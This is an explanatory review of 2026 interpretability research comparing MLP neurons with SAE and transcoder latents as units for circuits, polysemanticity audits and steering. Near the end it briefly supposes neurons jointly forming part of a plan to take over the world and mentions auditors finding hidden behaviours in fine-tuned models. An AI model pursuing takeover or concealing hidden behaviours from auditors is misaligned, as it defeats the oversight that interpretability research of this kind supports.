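In Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject–verb agreement, circuits made of neurons had to be far larger than circuits made of latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work put neurons at a disadvantage, partly by treating the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Each of those coordinates mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Using the hidden activations aᵢ instead made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

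The other choice was how to estimate a neuron's effect. Averaging gradients at several points, as Marks and colleagues did, can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one gradient:

score = (value on the original input − value on the changed input) × gradient

RelP takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. For example, if a neuron computes 3 × 4 = 12, each factor's value (measured from zero) times its gradient is 12, so the two scores add up to 24, twice the output. Halving the gradients makes each score 6, so they add up to the output.

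For each of four kinds of sentence, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the others to their means. On 40 new pairs, circuits of about 200 of the original model's neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, as Marks and colleagues define those terms. Circuits made from the latents of published SAEs were about equally sparse, even though they could include the reconstruction error as a node. Sparser circuits are therefore no longer a reason to prefer latents, at least on this task. The result fits Li and Subramani's finding that removing circuits of neurons did damage about as task-specific as removing circuits of latents.

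A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve 80% of the behaviour.

They also repeated the Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked out 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", which matched the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name another state's capital. This evidence is weaker because they selected the neurons by hand and left out 234 others that also had high scores.

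A test of a single neuron is easier to interpret. Across 50 similar questions, Arora and colleagues set one "say a capital" neuron to values between zero and twice its normal activation. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The edit was far smaller than the edits in many steering experiments on latents.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If neurons are good units, transcoders might simply learn them. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski looked for this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched the input and output directions of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. (A neuron with two input vectors responds most strongly along their sum or their difference,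 depending on the pole.)

The table shows how common copies were about two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Copies as a share of latents | Copies as a share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Copies are a minority of the latents in each dictionary but account for most of its activity, because they are active far more often than other latents. They are much rarer in early layers. They are also imperfect, and in one layer of the 4B model the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron.

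In the same layer, copies supplied nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's derivatives, the kind of match Olah proposed training for. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It stayed at about 0.3 when Shabalin and Piotrowski counted only the copies, and fell to about 0.05 when they counted only the other latents. A latent that faithfully combined a few neurons should have raised the similarity for this second group. Olah expected some mismatch even from a good transcoder if the layer uses superposition, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than the low overall similarity.

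#### A replacement model made of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the neurons themselves. In each layer, they kept only the most active poles for each token and set the rest to zero. By itself this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the result was a worse reconstruction than always guessing the average output. They then trained a linear correction for each layer,

ŷ = Wy + b

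where y is the output of the neurons they had kept. With the correction, the replacement model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than those of transcoders, and this pattern held across models. However, the reconstruction error was still higher. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no bearing on the model's behaviour.

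The KL divergence comparison may favour neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only on squared error. Karvonen's experiments with SAEs showed that a small correction of this kind can help a lot. Neurons did worse than the Gemma Scope transcoders on another measure, which is how much of the path from prompt to answer in an attribution graph avoids the error nodes.

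#### Agreement between training runs

Many of the latents that an SAE or transcoder learns change with the random seed used in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that appeared in both runs. The table's last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Latents in the dictionary | Shared by both runs | Shared copies of neurons | Other shared latents |
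|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

In dictionaries of up to 256,000 latents, most of the shared latents are copies of neurons. Widening the dictionary from 32,000 to a million latents added only about 12,000 shared ones, which is discouraging if you hope that a large enough dictionary will settle on a fixed set of features. But the number of shared latents that don't copy a neuron grew at every step, and in the largest dictionary they outnumbered the copies, so transcoders must also learn something stable besides copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a substantial number of shared latents that don't copy neurons in JumpReLU transcoders, but did not investigate what they represent.

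The latents that don't copy a neuron might be unstable partly because training barely changes them. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with almost zero for copies. Training lasted only about 490 million tokens, so these directions might have moved further with longer training. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents had moved far from their starting directions, including those that didn't copy a neuron.

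The share of latents that resemble neurons depends heavily on how the encoder is initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized it with neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. A dictionary can therefore reach a low training loss whether most of its latents are close to the model's neurons or far from them.

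#### An intervention on arithmetic

The best evidence that the copies matter comes from addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which Feucht and colleagues had already traced to 28 neurons in one layer. In three public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that copy these neurons. Ablating the contributions of these latents cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Ablating other latents that write to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

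This shows that the copies play the same role as the neurons they match. But the search began with neurons known to be important, so it gives little evidence of how often the latents that matter in other tasks are copies.

### Concepts that single neurons do not isolate

Transcoders did better than neurons in some of the same experiments. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each one. The chosen neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but in the text that activated them most strongly, they almost never responded to the right phrase. Transcoder latents did so in 75.6% of cases. A neuron could therefore separate the test examples for a phrase while responding most strongly to something else. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B A4B, where they matched 20.1% of the phrases. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into many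 small ones and uses only a few for each token, and it has far more neurons.

In a second example, on colour words, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 become active, but each also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond only to "red". If later layers use that combination, the latent is closer than any single neuron to the variable the model uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents the concepts that only transcoders isolate.

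Neurons are also less clear than transcoder latents at ordinary levels of activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two about equally easy to tell apart when they used only the examples that activated each unit most, but neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart when the examples came from the whole range of activations. An auditor who labels a neuron by its strongest examples may therefore misread it on most of the text where it is active.

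Apart from case studies such as the one on arithmetic, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured faithfulness only through derivatives. The attribution experiments showed that derivatives can poorly predict the effects of large edits. A latent that contributes little to the Jacobian match might still correctly predict the effect of removing it, but nobody has tested this across whole dictionaries.

### How many neurons have one main job

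In October 2026, the AI company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes a broader case for neurons. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. One of these, in an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects the V shapes in both. A neuron in a language model responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, and the addresses and the Bengali turned out to involve "pr" words too.

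Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases arise because neurons start responding to related patterns during training. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, the main argument for replacing neurons with a learned dictionary is weaker than most researchers assumed.

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

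The blogger thezvi points out that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons that a project started by Cammarata at OpenAI judged interpretable in 2023. Qwen3-32B is a much newer model, and the tests also differ. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the older figure counts the 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance in activation. The new figure is the share of neurons judged to have one main theme. A neuron can have a clear theme when strongly active and still fail the older test because its weaker activations follow no simple rule.

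GPT-2 XL's weights have not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion. The choice of criterion could have a much larger effect than sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one thing.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A determined reader can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a description is more convincing if it predicts something its author hasn't seen.

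#### Testing the descriptions

In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To decide whether a neuron's activations belong together, they traced which earlier units drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

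They also gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even an overly broad description would rule out most random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is better evidence about computation, because the score depends on how the rest of the model uses the neuron's output.

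*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons' outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, even though the prompts have little in common and an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from judging neurons only by their inputs, a practice that also misled researchers who chose SAE latents for steering.

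### From readable neurons to a complete explanation

Hindustan Times also reports an objection from Nanda that applies even if every neuron has an accurate label. Making sense of some of what neurons do does not guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects and another for socks could together form part of a plan to take over the world. To see how this could happen, suppose a later unit computes

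ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

where a is the activation of the "pointed objects" neuron and b is that of the "socks" neuron. If either is 1 and the other is 0, the result is 0. If both are 1, the result is 0.5. The labels for a and b are correct, but neither reveals what the later unit does when they occur together. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, and so nearly 900 billion pairs. Researchers can use the weights to look for units that read a particular combination, but they then have to explain the connections as well as the neurons.

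The objection is no reason to prefer SAEs, because latents can also combine in ways that their separate labels don't reveal. An SAE's reconstruction error may contain further variables with no labels.

The difficulty of a complete explanation depends partly on how many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts that their model had selected for each token, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models using the same limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, to around 290,000 in the 27B model. As in splice tests, an average loss can hide damage to rare behaviour.

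Needing many neurons to explain a behaviour is less of a problem if those neurons have related meanings. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

An auditor may also be able to use neurons without explaining the whole model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without additional training. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.
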